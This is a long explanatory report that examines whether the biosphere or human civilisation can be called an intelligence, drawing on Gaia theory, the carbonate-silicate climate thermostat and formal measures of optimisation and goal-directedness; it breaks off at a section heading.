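# Can the biosphere or civilisation be called an intelligence, and what would it be pursuing?

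## The proposal and its terms

Scientists, philosophers and novelists have suggested for well over a century that life on Earth as a whole, or humankind as a whole, is a kind of intelligence, but they have rarely meant the same thing by it. Some were thinking of the chemistry of the air, some of libraries and telegraph cables, and a few expected a conscious mind to emerge. Supporters of the idea have tended to say little about what such an intelligence would be trying to bring about.

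The proposal comes in three versions. According to the biosphere version, living things and their surroundings already form an intelligent system, and did so long before there were people. The humankind version places the intelligence in human beings, together with the institutions and machines that connect them. According to the planetary version, the Earth, with its life and its people working as one system, may become an intelligence in the future, even if neither the biosphere nor humankind is one now. Support for one version does little to support the others. For example, even if plankton and forests do keep the climate steady, it doesn't follow that the internet can think.

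### Where the versions came from

The planetary version has roots in nineteenth-century geology. The American geologist James Dwight Dana studied crustaceans on a voyage round the world that began in 1838, and concluded that evolution tends everywhere towards bigger heads and brains. He called this supposed law "cephalization". Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes how other geologists came to believe, because of it, that the Earth had entered an age of mind. Darwin thought the law was madness, and Moynihan agrees that Dana found the pattern he wanted. But the comparison between planet and brain caught on. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp set a cross-section of a telegraph cable beside one of a nerve fibre to show how alike they looked.

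Vladimir Vernadsky, the Russian geochemist who did much to establish the modern idea of the biosphere, built on Dana's law. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945), he estimated that organisms make up about a quarter of one per cent of the biosphere's weight but have produced a large share of its rock. He argued that humans were now having a similar effect. They were making billions of tons of iron, which seldom occurs in nature as a pure metal, and were also making aluminium, which he believed had never done so. He called the coming state of the biosphere, in which a united humankind rebuilds it by work and thought, the "noosphere", from the Greek for mind.

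This is a claim about influence. Vernadsky noted that people change the planet's chemistry unconsciously even more than consciously, and he admitted that nobody had explained how thought, which is not a form of energy, can change material processes. His noosphere is a planet that thinkers have altered, and his account doesn't require the planet itself to think.

Vernadsky credited the concept of the noosphere to the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who introduced it in lectures in 1927 and said he had worked it out with his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard, a palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the noosphere a religious meaning. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011), he argued that evolution produces increasingly complex and connected things, and that consciousness grows with complexity. Since people are now forming connections across the whole Earth,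 he concluded that humankind will converge on a shared super-consciousness, "a single vast grain of thought", and find spiritual union in it. The Vatican suppressed these views, and Teilhard's main works appeared only after his death in 1955. The weak point of his argument is the link between connection and consciousness. Human brains are densely connected and conscious, but this does not show that anything with enough connections becomes conscious.

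The idea that society is an organism is much older than Teilhard. Vidal (2021) traces it back through Herbert Spencer and Thomas Hobbes to the ancient Greeks. Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, developed the comparison extensively but did not extend it to the mind. In a passage that Heylighen quotes, he pointed out that higher animals have one part specialised for feeling and thought, whereas in a society consciousness is spread among all the members.

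In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. Its editors would keep in constant touch with every university and research institute, sort, summarise and compare what people knew, and send the results to schools, libraries and newspapers. Microfilm would let them keep copies in many countries, so that no single disaster could destroy the whole. Wells hoped the scheme would create an authority strong enough to direct the world's affairs, and he described the goal as "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself". He thought people had plenty of knowledge but no means of applying it, and he called the new world then struggling into existence "mentally defective and blind". His view therefore counts against the claim that humankind was already an intelligence in his day.

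The biosphere version came from the search for life on Mars. In the 1960s the British chemist James Lovelock advised an American team on how to detect it, and proposed that they examine the planet's air. Living things take raw materials from the atmosphere and release waste into it, so they should leave it in a state that chemistry alone would not maintain. In Earth's air, for example, oxygen and methane persist together although they react with each other. Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis went further in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (Lovelock and Margulis, 1974), which put forward the Gaia hypothesis. It holds that living things act as a single entity that regulates the chemistry of the Earth's surface, and possibly the climate, and so keeps the planet fit for life. The evidence for this is still in dispute.

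Lovelock connected regulation to intelligence later, in *Gaia* (1979), where he described intelligence as the ability to answer questions correctly, especially questions that bear on a system's survival. By this standard an oven with a thermostat just qualifies, since it correctly answers one question, whether it is too hot. He ranked the human body's unconscious control of its own temperature far higher, and expected Gaia to operate at about that level. He concluded that if Gaia exists, it is "intelligent in this limited sense at the least". Because even an oven can meet this standard, the claim that the biosphere is intelligent becomes easy to accept but much less surprising.

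Lovelock also wondered whether humankind might serve as Gaia's nervous system and brain. He gave the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, which astronomers could see coming and engineers could push aside with rockets and hydrogen bombs. This would protect the biosphere from a danger that no automatic process could detect in advance. He wrote that Gaia was already awake through human beings, but that they were not yet a truly collective species. Astrobiologists revived the idea in 2022 under the name "planetary intelligence".

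Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, combined Gaia with Teilhard's idea of a converging humankind in *The Global Brain* (1982), the book that gave the internet-age idea its name. Russell imagined a cell in the human body that attributes the body's steady temperature to luck, and suggested that people who attribute the Earth's long habitability to luck make the same mistake. The analogy depends on the disputed claim that a planet resembles a body, so it will persuade mainly those who already accept that claim.

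After the World Wide Web arrived in 1991, writers applied Russell's phrase "global brain" to the network itself. Heylighen uses it as a metaphor for the collectively intelligent network that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. No person or machine controls this network. He wants to turn the metaphor into a scientific model, and he criticises a popular argument for the global brain. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had suggested that a new level of organisation emerges at around 10 billion components, because the brain has about that many neurons and the Earth would soon have nearly that many people. Heylighen replies that the usual estimate for the brain is 100 billion neurons, and that the argument does not explain how or why the new level would emerge.

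### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement in this literature is about the meaning of words such as "biosphere". Vernadsky meant a region made up of the lower atmosphere, the oceans and the top few kilometres of the land, most of it inert matter. Lovelock and Margulis meant only the organisms, and used "Gaia" for the organisms together with the parts of the Earth they interact with. The most useful definition for judging the proposal falls between Vernadsky's and theirs, and covers all life on Earth plus the matter and energy it exchanges with air, water and rock. A compost heap is a small sample of the biosphere in this sense, because it includes worms and bacteria as well as the air, moisture and kitchen scraps that pass through them.

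Civilisation is humankind together with its institutions, culture and technology. Lovelock gave the example of the bicycle, which is found everywhere even though very few people could make an iron bar from ore, and fewer still could make a bicycle from iron bars. The geologist Peter Haff uses the term "technosphere" for the linked systems of transport, communication, administration and industry that run on fossil fuels and other energy. Anyone who boils an electric kettle relies on many of these systems, from the power station and the grid to the office that sends the bill.

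An agent is a system that receives inputs from an environment distinct from itself and acts on that environment to achieve goals. A cat stalking a sparrow is an agent because it sees and hears its surroundings and moves to catch the bird.

Feedback occurs when the result of a process alters the process. The standard example is again the kitchen oven. Lovelock (2003), in *The living Earth*, lists the parts it needs: a sensor, which measures the gap between the actual temperature and the one the cook has set, and an amplifier, which magnifies that gap so that a small error is enough to switch the heat on or off. Feedback is negative when it opposes a change, as it does here, and positive when it enlarges one. The Gaia hypothesis has to account for equivalent parts in the planet, even though nobody has set a target temperature for it. Lovelock and Margulis granted that a process which happens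 to warm a cooling Earth is not enough, and that something must also sense the trend and control the response. They did not claim to have identified the exact mechanism.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, but it falls far short of this definition because it can do almost nothing else.

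### Three questions in one

Asking whether the biosphere or civilisation is an intelligence means asking at least three things: whether it is one system with a boundary, whether that system pursues an outcome, and how capable it is. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A candle flame has a fairly clear edge but pursues nothing. A thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, which looks at least a little like pursuit, but it can do nothing else. The world's scientists have together worked out the structure of DNA and the age of the universe, which takes great capability, but it is an open question whether they form one system or are just many people who read one another's work.

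A boundary separates a system from its environment, so that an observer can identify what goes in and what the system does. Lovelock and Margulis reasoned that a living thing keeps itself in order by taking in useful energy and getting rid of waste, so its boundary lies where the waste leaves. A person's boundary is the skin, and they argued that the boundary of life as a whole is the outer edge of the atmosphere, where the Earth gives off its waste heat to space as infrared radiation. There is also a vaguer inner boundary, at the depth where rock is still unaffected by what happens on the surface. This tells us where Gaia's edge would be if Gaia were one system, but it does not show that everything inside acts together, and Lovelock later conceded that flames, hurricanes and refrigerators also take in energy and throw off waste. Civilisation's boundary is even harder to draw, because a wheat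 field belongs to both civilisation and the biosphere.

"Bounded" here means having an edge, with an environment beyond it to act on, as some formal definitions of intelligence require. People disagree about whether the biosphere or civilisation is bounded in this sense. The word can cause confusion because it can also mean limited in resources, as when economists call a shopper's rationality bounded because she lacks the time and attention to compare every brand of coffee. Nobody disputes that the biosphere and civilisation are bounded in that second sense, since the biosphere receives a limited amount of sunlight and civilisation has a limited number of people, machines and hours.

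The early writers are least careful about outcomes. Lovelock and Margulis wrote that the atmosphere appears to be "a contrivance specifically constituted for a set of purposes". Lovelock later denied that either of them had proposed a teleological hypothesis, meaning one that explains events by the purposes they serve. The two statements are hard to reconcile without an explanation of what "purposes" meant. The outcome also need not be one that people would choose. Moynihan recounts a 1912 French novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which people build machines for their own ends and slowly, without noticing, come to live for the machines' upkeep, as cells in a vast organism that has no experiences.

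Capability is a matter of degree, and power is a poor measure of it. Vernadsky was right that humankind had become a geological force, but glaciers are geological forces too. The range of problems a system can solve is a better measure, and the candidates differ widely on it. Heylighen considers Gaia rather primitive compared with the global brain. He also judged that Wikipedia, though similar to the encyclopaedia Wells wanted, was still far from an active and autonomous brain.

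Intelligence and consciousness are separate questions, although Teilhard and Wells treated them as one. The body, for example, controls its temperature very well without being aware of it. This report covers only intelligence.

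## Optimisation without an agent

Optimising something usually means making it as good as possible for a purpose, and a purpose seems to need an agent who has it. Some writers on AI have tried to define optimisation without an agent. If they succeed, we can ask whether a planet optimises before settling the harder question of whether it is an agent.

### Flint's definition

Alex Flint proposed a definition of this kind in *The ground of optimization* (2020). It applies to a whole physical system, so a building site includes the builders as well as the bricks. The system's configuration space is the set of all arrangements its parts could take. An optimising system moves unaided into a small group of these arrangements, the target set, from a much larger surrounding group, the basin of attraction. It must still end up in the target set when disturbed on the way.

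A ball in a valley passes this test because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts. A shove halfway down changes its path but not where it stops. A tree is a more impressive example. Flint imagines a sealed plot of soil and air, a hundred metres on each side. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms inside is a thin haze of gas, and only a minute fraction contain a living tree. Yet if the plot starts with a seed, a sapling or a half-grown tree, it moves towards containing a full-grown one. Cutting off branches changes what the full-grown tree looks like but doesn't stop the plot from producing one, and even a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk.

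A satellite doesn't meet the definition, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. But this depends on which target we choose. Thin air slows a satellite in a low orbit until it falls, so that satellite does meet the definition if the target is wreckage on the ground. The definition doesn't specify a target, which becomes a problem when the system is a planet.

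Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticises the idea that a system optimises a quantity whenever that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, so it would count as an optimiser, which seems absurd. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski. The cap is not an optimiser under Flint's definition, because the basin and the target set are the same. Both consist of the arrangements with the water inside, since spilled water does not return to the bottle.

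Filan's other example is harder to deal with. Without a working liver Filan would die and earn nothing, so the rejected definition implies that the liver optimises Filan's bank balance. Flint replies that a person at work in an economy is an optimising system for money, but that there is generally no answer to which part does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. If Flint is right, we could find that the Earth is an optimising system without learning whether life has anything to do with it. Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, but knew of none when reviewing the essay later.

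One of the three measures by which Flint grades optimising systems is robustness, the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. Adding a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a fence. The robot also adds a weakness, since one flipped bit in its memory may disable it.

Duality is how clearly an observer can tell the optimiser apart from what it optimises. With a robot and a ball, the distinction is easy to make. A tree can't be divided this way, because its DNA can do nothing without the cells around it, and those cells depend on the roots and leaves.

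A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as good at reaching that target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill. No change that small will redirect a ball that has no robot pushing it, and growing a tree with differently shaped leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

### Yudkowsky's measure

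Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts from the result. Rank all the possible states from best to worst according to what the optimiser prefers, and find the share that are at least as good as the state it reached. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimisation power = −log₂ (states at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible states)

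If the optimiser reaches the single best of 1,024 states, the share of states at least as good is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the optimiser reaches the second-best of eight outcomes, so the share is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the share halves.

The score depends on how the possible outcomes are ranked. Suppose a planet could have any of 1,024 climates, and the one it has is the best of them for rainforest. That climate scores 10 bits when ranked by suitability for rainforest. If the same climate comes 512th in a ranking for penguins, it scores 1 bit, and if it comes last in a ranking for a microbe that thrives in boiling water, it scores 0 bits. For any outcome, some ranking puts it first, so a high score means little until we know where the ranking came from.

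Yudkowsky proposes inferring a system's preferences from part of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. This is worth doing only if the preferences predict the rest better, or more concisely, than a plain description of the system's behaviour. For example, saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to the observation that it always does.

The measure also needs a baseline, which is the chance of each state with no optimiser at work. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what should count as a random try. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a fairly high score can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests there wasn't one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

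### Life on Earth

Flint mentions life on Earth only in passing. A ball pushed past the outer rim of its basin rolls into another valley or stays put, and Flint says that a system beyond its rim has died. Flint then describes an existential catastrophe as one that takes the optimising system of life on Earth beyond its outer rim. Flint therefore treats life on Earth as an optimising system, but doesn't say what its target set is.

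A suitable target is surprisingly hard to specify. If the target is an Earth with life on it, the basin is the same set of arrangements as the target, and life is like the bottle cap. A narrower target works better: an Earth on which organisms occupy nearly every place that can support them. From a few survivors, life tends to multiply and spread back towards that state. Something like this may have happened several times. The geoscientist James Kasting, in Nautilus' *The Gaia Hypothesis Is Still Giving Us Feedback* (2014), writes that the oceans may have frozen over completely at least three times, and that life survived.

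On this reading, life on Earth is very robust. Like a tree, it lacks duality, because natural selection is a process and no separate part of the planet does the optimising. No obvious small change would retarget it. But the reading fits awkwardly with the usual meaning of "existential catastrophe", which concerns humankind. If people died out but bacteria survived, life would still be well inside its basin of attraction.

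On Yudkowsky's measure, the score for life on Earth depends on how possible outcomes are ranked. Nearly all the ways of arranging the planet's atoms are lifeless, so ranking living arrangements highest gives an enormous number of bits, while ranking bare rock highest gives almost none. The biosphere has no ranking of its own. Individual animals arguably have preferences, but a lion and a gazelle would rank the outcomes of a chase in opposite orders.

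### The objection from entropy

Physics seems to rule out optimising systems as Flint described them, because he treated them as physically closed. An optimising system goes from many possible states to few, which looks like a fall in entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder). But by the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system tends to rise. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), adds that the laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so two different starting states can never lead to exactly the same final state. A closed system therefore cannot bring all the states in a broad basin into a small target set.

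Flint accepts that a tree in a sealed chamber will eventually run out of energy, die and decay into gas. But people say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will fall apart one day. Flint suggests either assuming that something outside the system supplies it with power, or saying only that the system tends towards its target up to a certain time.

Besides power from outside, the system needs somewhere to put the entropy. Daniel C lists the options for an agent that puts something in order: it can release waste heat into the surroundings, store a record of the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already has about the thing. The rolling ball releases heat, and it can reach the same spot from many starting points because friction warms the grass differently each time.

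The Earth takes in sunlight and sheds its waste heat to space, so the objection does not exclude the biosphere. The universe as a whole, however, is an extremely weak optimising system at best. If it were optimising for disorder, its target set would be almost as large as its basin, because, as Flint points out, nearly all possible states are disordered.

### A thermostat without life

The early Earth seems to have stayed mostly above freezing, even though the young Sun was about 30 per cent dimmer than it is now. Lovelock credited living things with this. *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* (Walker, Hays and Kasting, 1981) proposed a mechanism involving rain and rock that can work without life. This mechanism is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to infer intelligence from optimisation.

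This mechanism is the carbonate-silicate cycle. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and makes a weak acid, which slowly eats away silicate rocks such as granite. Rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea, where calcium and carbon combine into calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. The movement of the Earth's plates drags some of this carbonate deep underground. Heat and pressure there turn it back into silicate rock and free the carbon dioxide, which returns to the air through volcanoes. Kasting (2019), in *The Goldilocks Planet?*, sums up the cycle, leaving out magnesium, as a single reaction that runs to the right at the surface and to the left at depth:

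CaSiO₃ + CO₂ ↔ CaCO₃ + SiO₂

The cycle steadies the temperature because rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, is faster in a warm, wet climate, while volcanoes release the gas whatever the climate. When the planet cools, weathering slows and carbon dioxide builds up until its greenhouse effect warms the surface again. When the planet warms, weathering speeds up and removes more of the gas. The speed of a chemical reaction serves the same function as the sensor in an oven, without anyone having to set a temperature.

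Walker and colleagues put rough numbers on this, which they admitted were speculative:

W/W₀ = (P/P₀)^0.3 × e^(ΔT/13.7)

Here W is the rate of weathering, P is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the air, ΔT is the difference from today's average temperature in degrees Celsius, and the zeros mark present values. If the Sun dimmed enough to cool the Earth by 5 degrees, weathering would drop to e^(−5/13.7), or about 69 per cent of its present rate, and carbon dioxide would accumulate. Combined with their estimate of the greenhouse effect, the equation predicts that the planet would settle at about 3.4 degrees below today's temperature, with 2.3 times as much carbon dioxide in the air. The feedback therefore offsets only part of the cooling. For a Sun 25 per cent dimmer, it cuts the cooling from 36 degrees to 18, which would still leave the average temperature below freezing. They suggested that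 more active volcanoes or a smaller area of land could have offset the rest.

Kasting estimates that the cycle takes about half a million years to recycle the carbon dioxide in the air, the oceans and living things. That is too slow to offset emissions from fossil fuels but fast enough to keep pace with the Sun, which brightens by about 1 per cent every hundred million years. The cycle can also thaw a frozen planet. Ice nearly stops the weathering, and Walker and colleagues calculated that volcanoes at their present rate would then build up one atmosphere of carbon dioxide pressure within 20 million years, enough to melt the ice.

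The cycle fits Flint's definition well. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) treats it as a dynamical system that settles at the climates where volcanic supply and weathering balance. Those climates are the target set, and the basin is wide enough to include a planet covered in ice. A planet can fall outside the basin if its surface runs short of fresh rock, because weathering then stops responding to warmth. Kasting notes that such a planet could end up hot and dry like Venus. Retargeting is possible but takes more than a microscopic change. On the 1981 equations, doubling volcanic output would raise the resting temperature by about 3 degrees.

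Organisms take part in the cycle today, mainly by making shells from the carbonate, but Kasting argues that carbonate would settle out of the sea without them. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) supports this with a simulation of a lifeless Earth, which stays habitable for 4.5 billion years while the Sun brightens by about 30 per cent. In the Nautilus article, Kasting expects that a lifeless Earth would be perhaps a little warmer than ours but still habitable.

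The evidence from the real Earth is more mixed. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, measured how far global temperature has swung over periods of different lengths. Without stabilising feedback, temperature should follow a random walk, with the typical swing growing with the square root of time. Over periods of about 4,000 to 400,000 years, the swings do not grow, which is good evidence of stabilising feedback and fits the expected speed of weathering. Over longer periods they grow again. They suggest that the balance point drifts as mountains rise or land plants evolve and change how easily rock weathers, and that luck may have helped to keep the Earth habitable.

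*The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) leaves open whether survivorship bias has led people to overrate the thermostat, since there would be no observers on planets where it failed. According to UC Riverside (2025), whose geologist Andy Ridgwell co-wrote *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate*, some early ice ages covered the whole planet, so smooth regulation by weathering cannot be the full explanation. The rest of the explanation involves the burial of carbon in the ocean.

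These doubts concern how well the thermostat works over many millions of years. Over a few hundred thousand, rain and rock form a reasonably good optimising system, and nobody thinks they are intelligent. So showing that the biosphere or civilisation is an optimising system is not enough to show that it is intelligent. The cycle also lowers life's score on Yudkowsky's measure. If, say, half of all lifeless planets like ours would stay mild, a mild climate counts for only 1 bit, however unlikely a random mixture of gases would be to produce it.

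The cycle lacks breadth. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and weathering has only one response to one kind of disturbance. A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Otherwise, runaway global warming would count as an agent whose aim is a rising temperature. Flint does not claim that optimisation is enough, and classes the tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. Optimisation may not even be necessary, since Flint also describes a face-recognition program as an AI system but not an optimising one.

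Optimisation narrows the search for a goal, because an outcome that a system keeps returning to after disturbances is a reasonable candidate. For the biosphere, the obvious candidate is a habitable Earth, but rain, rock and volcanoes might have kept the Earth habitable without life.

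## When an outcome counts as a goal

A system can repeatedly bring about an outcome without pursuing it. The heart, for example, pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and slowly wears out. All three are tendencies, since hearts regularly do them, but they differ in other ways.

A heart's wearing out is only a tendency. Its thump is a side effect of the valves closing, and a heart that pumped silently would do its owner just as much good. Pumping is the heart's biological function. On one influential account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, so hearts are for pumping because pumping kept our ancestors alive. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, prefer to base what a part is supposed to do on how the organism keeps itself going now. Both accounts count pumping, but not thumping, as a function of the heart.

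A part can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart that barely pumps still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it faulty. A goal, by contrast, explains what a system does, because the system adjusts its behaviour to reach it. When someone stands up quickly, their blood pressure falls, sensors in the arteries detect the fall, and nerves speed up the heart until the pressure recovers. Steady blood pressure looks more like a goal than pumping does, but the system that maintains it includes the arteries and the brain as well as the heart. There can also be goals without functions. A cat chasing a spot of torchlight has the goal of catching it, although evolution never favoured catching torchlight.

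### The triviality argument

Economists and AI researchers often write goals as utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. But it is easy to write down a utility function that any given behaviour maximises, so maximising one isn't enough to show that a system has a goal.

Take any system, and suppose we have a rule that gives its next action after every possible history. Then define:

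U(history, action) = 1 if the rule gives that action after that history, and 0 if not

Any system gets the highest possible score on a function that gives 1 for each step matching what the system actually does and 0 for each step that differs. A river that bends left, right and then left again scores 3 out of 3 on the function that rewards exactly those bends. The same method works for a creature that only twitches, an example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a function worth zero everywhere also fits every system, because all behaviours then tie for best. They add that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

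McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a more general result. They describe a system by the goal and the beliefs about its surroundings that an observer could consistently attribute to it. They showed that for any system that doesn't behave randomly, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only best choice. For example, an observer can always suppose the system believes that departing even once from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal. They doubt that this would often be a useful explanation of a real agent, but the result means that we can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

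*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. But it also says that Shah overlooked a connection between consistent preferences and goals. So saying only that the biosphere "optimises something" tells us nothing about the biosphere.

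Some things may still have goals. We derived the river's utility function by recording its bends after they formed, so we can't use it to predict which way the river will turn next. Attributing a goal is useful only if it lets us predict behaviour we have not yet seen, which is the standard Yudkowsky set for preferences.

### Which functions to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict which utility functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by leaving out the system's own actions and considering only their effects on the world. This excludes the function that rewards the river's bends as such. It isn't enough alone, because someone could still write a function that rewards water for being exactly where the river puts it.

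A second restriction is to penalise complicated functions. A list of every movement a mouse makes is about as long as the behaviour it describes, whereas "reach the cheese" is short and covers thousands of different movements. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a "device" description of a system, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with an "agent" description, which gives the function that the system optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given how it behaved. The method gives simpler functions a higher prior probability, so a goal tailor-made to fit the behaviour starts with a lower one.

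McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework shows which goals an observer may attribute, but not which of those goals are natural or useful. They suspect that the answer involves limited resources, such as limited memory.

### Feedback and recovery

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, was an early attempt to explain purpose without reference to minds. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper describes purposeful behaviour as heading for some final condition, with signals from the goal correcting it by negative feedback. A torpedo that steers towards its target fits this description, but a clock does not, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition, even though people make clocks for a purpose. The signals can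 also come before the movement instead of during it, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim.

They treated prediction as a further step. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This ranks purposes well, but feedback is a weak test of whether a purpose exists. Rain and rock steady the Earth's temperature by negative feedback, yet few people would say that they have that purpose.

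The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal in patterns of behaviour. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adopts his view that all goal-directed things share two features, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) finds both in thermostats, torpedoes, animals looking for food, developing embryos and even evolution. McShea argues that in each case something moves about within a larger structure.

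Both features are too easy to find, since even the ball in a valley from *The ground of optimization* has them. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises the same worry about flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells, all of which can be stable. If we call something an agent whenever we can identify a state it seems to prefer, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes a cell from a flame.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) suggests that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies behaviour that would otherwise seem to have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This gets it food, but we can describe the pattern without mentioning food, because one stimulus always triggers one movement. Another animal might dig, climb, wait or give chase, depending on what it senses. These movements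 may have no trigger or muscle action in common, but each tends to get the animal fed, so the goal belongs in the explanation. Bennett's condition is stricter than plasticity alone, because the animal must reach the outcome by different kinds of action as well as from different places.

### Goals as good predictions

Bennett was refining the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from the thing's material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict that it will do what it is supposed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. Dennett says that this works for hearts too. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want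 given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really does have beliefs and desires.

This seems open to the triviality argument again. A lectern stays where it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replies that this story doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to match.

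A harder objection is that goals may exist only for observers who don't know enough physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move in ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other finger movements, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

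Abel and colleagues are less sure that there is a fact about whether a system has a meaningful goal. They think it depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices that includes a standard for which goals are meaningful. They suggest that predictive power might be that standard, but leave open which standards we can defend. They are right that someone has to choose. But once we have chosen predictive power, the results are not up to us, and rewording our description of the lectern won't make its supposed beliefs useful for predicting anything new.

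### Putting a number on it

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function. A clumsy agent can still have a goal, so the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it constructs a model that does exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible. This is where "maximum entropy" comes in, and it keeps the model from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. The score comes from whichever model best predicts the real behaviour. For a single choice among n actions, it is:

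MEG = average of [log P(action taken) − log(1/n)]

P is the probability the best model assigned to the action the system took, and the logarithms are natural. For a series of choices, we add the terms.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese, and walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to arise by chance.

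MacDermott and colleagues tested a program that moved through a small simulated grid towards a goal area while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the program's score for pursuing it fell. Many ways of behaving succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that anything was trying. But the score stayed high when they let the method search for the function that best fitted the behaviour, because the program was heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this better. This is a reason to be cautious about very broad goals such as "keep the planet habitable".

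MEG would give a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off a score of 0.69 per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but it doesn't test whether the goal adds anything to a simple account of the mechanism, which is what Dennett and Bennett want to know. Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices addresses that question more directly.

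Another limitation matters more for planets. Observing what happened is not enough to measure MEG, because it requires trying out different behaviours in the system's environment. Researchers can do this with a simulated mouse, but with the Earth they would have to rely on a computer model and hope it was accurate.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise further objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there is no cheese in the maze, we cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one that is just walking about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path leads into it, we cannot tell whether the mouse wanted to go there. A score of zero seems reasonable in such cases if we read it as an absence of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues say we should read low scores. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the calculations can become intractable when several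 agents respond to one another, as two mice racing for the same cheese would. Their most serious objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

### Four tests

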